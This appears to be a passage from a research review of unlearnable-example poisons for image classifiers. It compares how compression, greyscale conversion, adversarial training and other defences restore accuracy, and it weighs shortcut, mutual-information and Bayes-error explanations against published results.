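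The 2023 detection paper by Zhu and colleagues proves that if the poisoner's limit is more than four times the victim's, some noise can keep the data linearly separable even after the adversary's changes. A ratio that large isn't necessary, since SEM still works when the poisoner's limit is only twice the victim's.

The exact thresholds are uncertain because the published results differ. At 2/255, Liu and colleagues measured 87.04% accuracy for EM, while Zhu and colleagues measured 52.81%. At 8/255, Liu and colleagues measured 71.72% for AR, nine points below their clean baseline, while Zhu and colleagues found almost no loss.

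### Compression and where the noise lies

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from a uniform shade to fine checkerboards. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, more coarsely for fine patterns than for broad ones, so faint, fine detail disappears first. It usually also stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness.

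Zhu and colleagues compressed the training images strongly, at quality settings between 6 and 30 out of 100. At 30, accuracy was above 80% for all seven poisons tested. For EM it was 86.30%, compared with 88.17% for clean data. Liu and colleagues tested a wider range of settings and also removed colour.

| Training data | No compression | JPEG 90 | JPEG 50 | JPEG 30 | JPEG 10 | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
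| Clean | 91.45% | 90.99% | 87.87% | 87.67% | 83.90% | 88.84% |
| EM | 24.82% | 25.75% | 55.12% | 70.94% | 80.94% | 89.15% |
| AR | 17.57% | 53.53% | 86.53% | 87.64% | 83.35% | 38.38% |
| AP (targeted) | 19.11% | 20.10% | 78.69% | 84.01% | 83.14% | 19.38% |
| Synthetic patches | 23.92% | 26.17% | 34.72% | 40.20% | 79.34% | 82.79% |
| PIL | 12.87% | 35.26% | 50.87% | 58.37% | 76.71% | 17.01% |

The two papers' results for EM at quality 30 differ by 15 points, but in both, EM has lost most of its effect by quality 10.

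These results show that the poisons alter the image at different scales. AR noise follows a rule within 3-by-3 windows, so it consists of fine detail, which moderate compression removes. Each synthetic patch is 8 pixels wide, the size of a JPEG block, so it mainly changes the block's average shade. In the standard JPEG tables, quality 30 rounds that average to steps of about 3.3 on the 0–255 scale, and quality 10 rounds it to steps of 10. The patches change values by about 4.6 on average, so they should mostly survive at quality 30 and mostly vanish at quality 10, which matches the jump from 40.20% to 79.34%.

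EM noise lies mainly in colour. For example, raising red by 8 and lowering green by 4 barely changes a pixel's brightness, so greyscale conversion would erase that pattern. Converting the images to greyscale raises accuracy under EM to the level of clean data but does almost nothing against AP or PIL, so their noise must change brightness.

The shortcut account is compatible with all of this, because removing the pattern forces the network to use the picture. But it doesn't predict where the pattern will be, so it can't predict which kind of compression will work.

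A more direct test is to look for transformations that break the shortcut. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, trained a ResNet-18 on poisoned images until it relied on the noise. They then froze it and searched for combinations of up to 18 transformations, such as shearing and blurring, that raised its loss while keeping the images recognisable. A new ResNet-18 trained with these transformations reached 80.0% on EM, compared with 77.29% for random combinations from the same set, so targeting the shortcut added less than three points. The gain was larger on NTGA, where the figures were 85.88% and 80.28%. When they applied learned combinations to new poisons, random ones did better on AR and DeepConfuse, which is expected if different poisons use different patterns.

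### Information estimates under defences

If poisoning works by lowering the mutual information between clean and poisoned features, a defence that restores accuracy should also restore mutual information. Zhu and colleagues estimated both with a ResNet-18. The table includes adversarial training at 8/255; UEraser, which distorts each image in several ways and trains on the version with the highest loss; and image shortcut squeezing (ISS), a compression defence. All gaps are relative to clean data under the same defence, and accuracy gaps are in percentage points.

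| Defence | MI gap, random noise | Accuracy gap, EM | MI gap, EM | Accuracy gap, MI-UE | MI gap, MI-UE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0375 | 70.28 | 0.0722 | 84.50 | 0.2153 |
| Adversarial training | 0.0524 | 0.53 | 0.0731 | 14.54 | 0.0915 |
| UEraser | 0.0402 | 1.87 | 0.0439 | 25.14 | 0.1308 |
| ISS | 0.0350 | −0.07 | 0.0379 | 1.36 | 0.0732 |

The effect of adversarial training on error-minimizing (EM) poisons is hard for this account to explain. The training recovers almost all of the lost accuracy, but the mutual information (MI) gap is slightly larger than before.

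Part of EM's MI gap under adversarial training may have nothing to do with poisoning, because harmless random noise also has a larger gap there, 0.0524 instead of 0.0375 under ordinary training. Subtracting the gap for random noise leaves 0.0347 for EM under ordinary training and 0.0207 under adversarial training. This excess falls by only 40%, while the accuracy gap falls by 99%. For the other eight poisons, the excess falls by 70% to 88%, so the change in baseline is a better explanation for them.

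The account can fit EM only if the harm begins abruptly at an excess between 0.0207 and 0.0347. The results for MI-UE rule out a single threshold of this kind. Under adversarial training, MI-UE's excess is 0.0391, which is higher than EM's under ordinary training, yet accuracy falls by 14.5 points instead of 70. The threshold could differ between training methods, but then the information estimate alone would not explain the failure.

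Compression gives a similar split. EM's MI gap falls to 0.0379, almost the same as for random noise, as the account predicts. But MI-UE's gap is 0.0732 after compression, as large as EM's without any defence, and it loses only 1.36 points of accuracy.

The results for UEraser fit the MI explanation best. Under this defence, AP, REM, SEM and MI-UE each still reduce accuracy by more than 22 points, and they also have the four largest MI gaps. Over all nine poisons, the rank correlation between the accuracy gap and the MI gap is 0.83, calculated here from the published figures. The MI estimates therefore respond to something that often accompanies the loss of accuracy but probably doesn't cause it, since a network can have a large MI gap and still classify clean images well.

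### The accounts against the conditions

In the table below, "predicted" means that the result follows from the account, "compatible" means that the result is consistent with the account but does not follow from it, and "unexplained" means that the result conflicts with the account or needs a further cause. The entries refer mainly to EM noise on CIFAR-10, but the row for wrongly labelled features refers to AP.

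The covariance and feature collapse accounts share a row because Zhu and colleagues do not report feature spreads under these defences, so nothing contradicts either. The Bayes error account correctly implies that EM should do little harm when poisoned data is mixed with clean data, because EM noise leaves the labels easy to predict. But the labels are just as predictable when one whole class carries the noise, and the model still fails on that class. The account also does not explain why adversarial training and compression restore accuracy, since adversarial training does not change the poisoned data's Bayes error and compression cannot lower it.

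| Account | Part of the data poisoned | One whole class poisoned | Adversarial training | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, linear or not | Predicted | Predicted; unexplained for AR and GUE on CIFAR-100 | Predicted at matching limits | Compatible |
| Real features with the wrong labels | Compatible | Compatible | Predicted | Compatible |
| Mutual information | Compatible | Compatible | Unexplained | Predicted for EM; unexplained for MI-UE |
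| Within-class covariance and feature collapse | Compatible, unmeasured | Compatible, unmeasured | Compatible, unmeasured | Compatible, unmeasured |
| Bayes error | Predicted | Unexplained | Unexplained | Unexplained |
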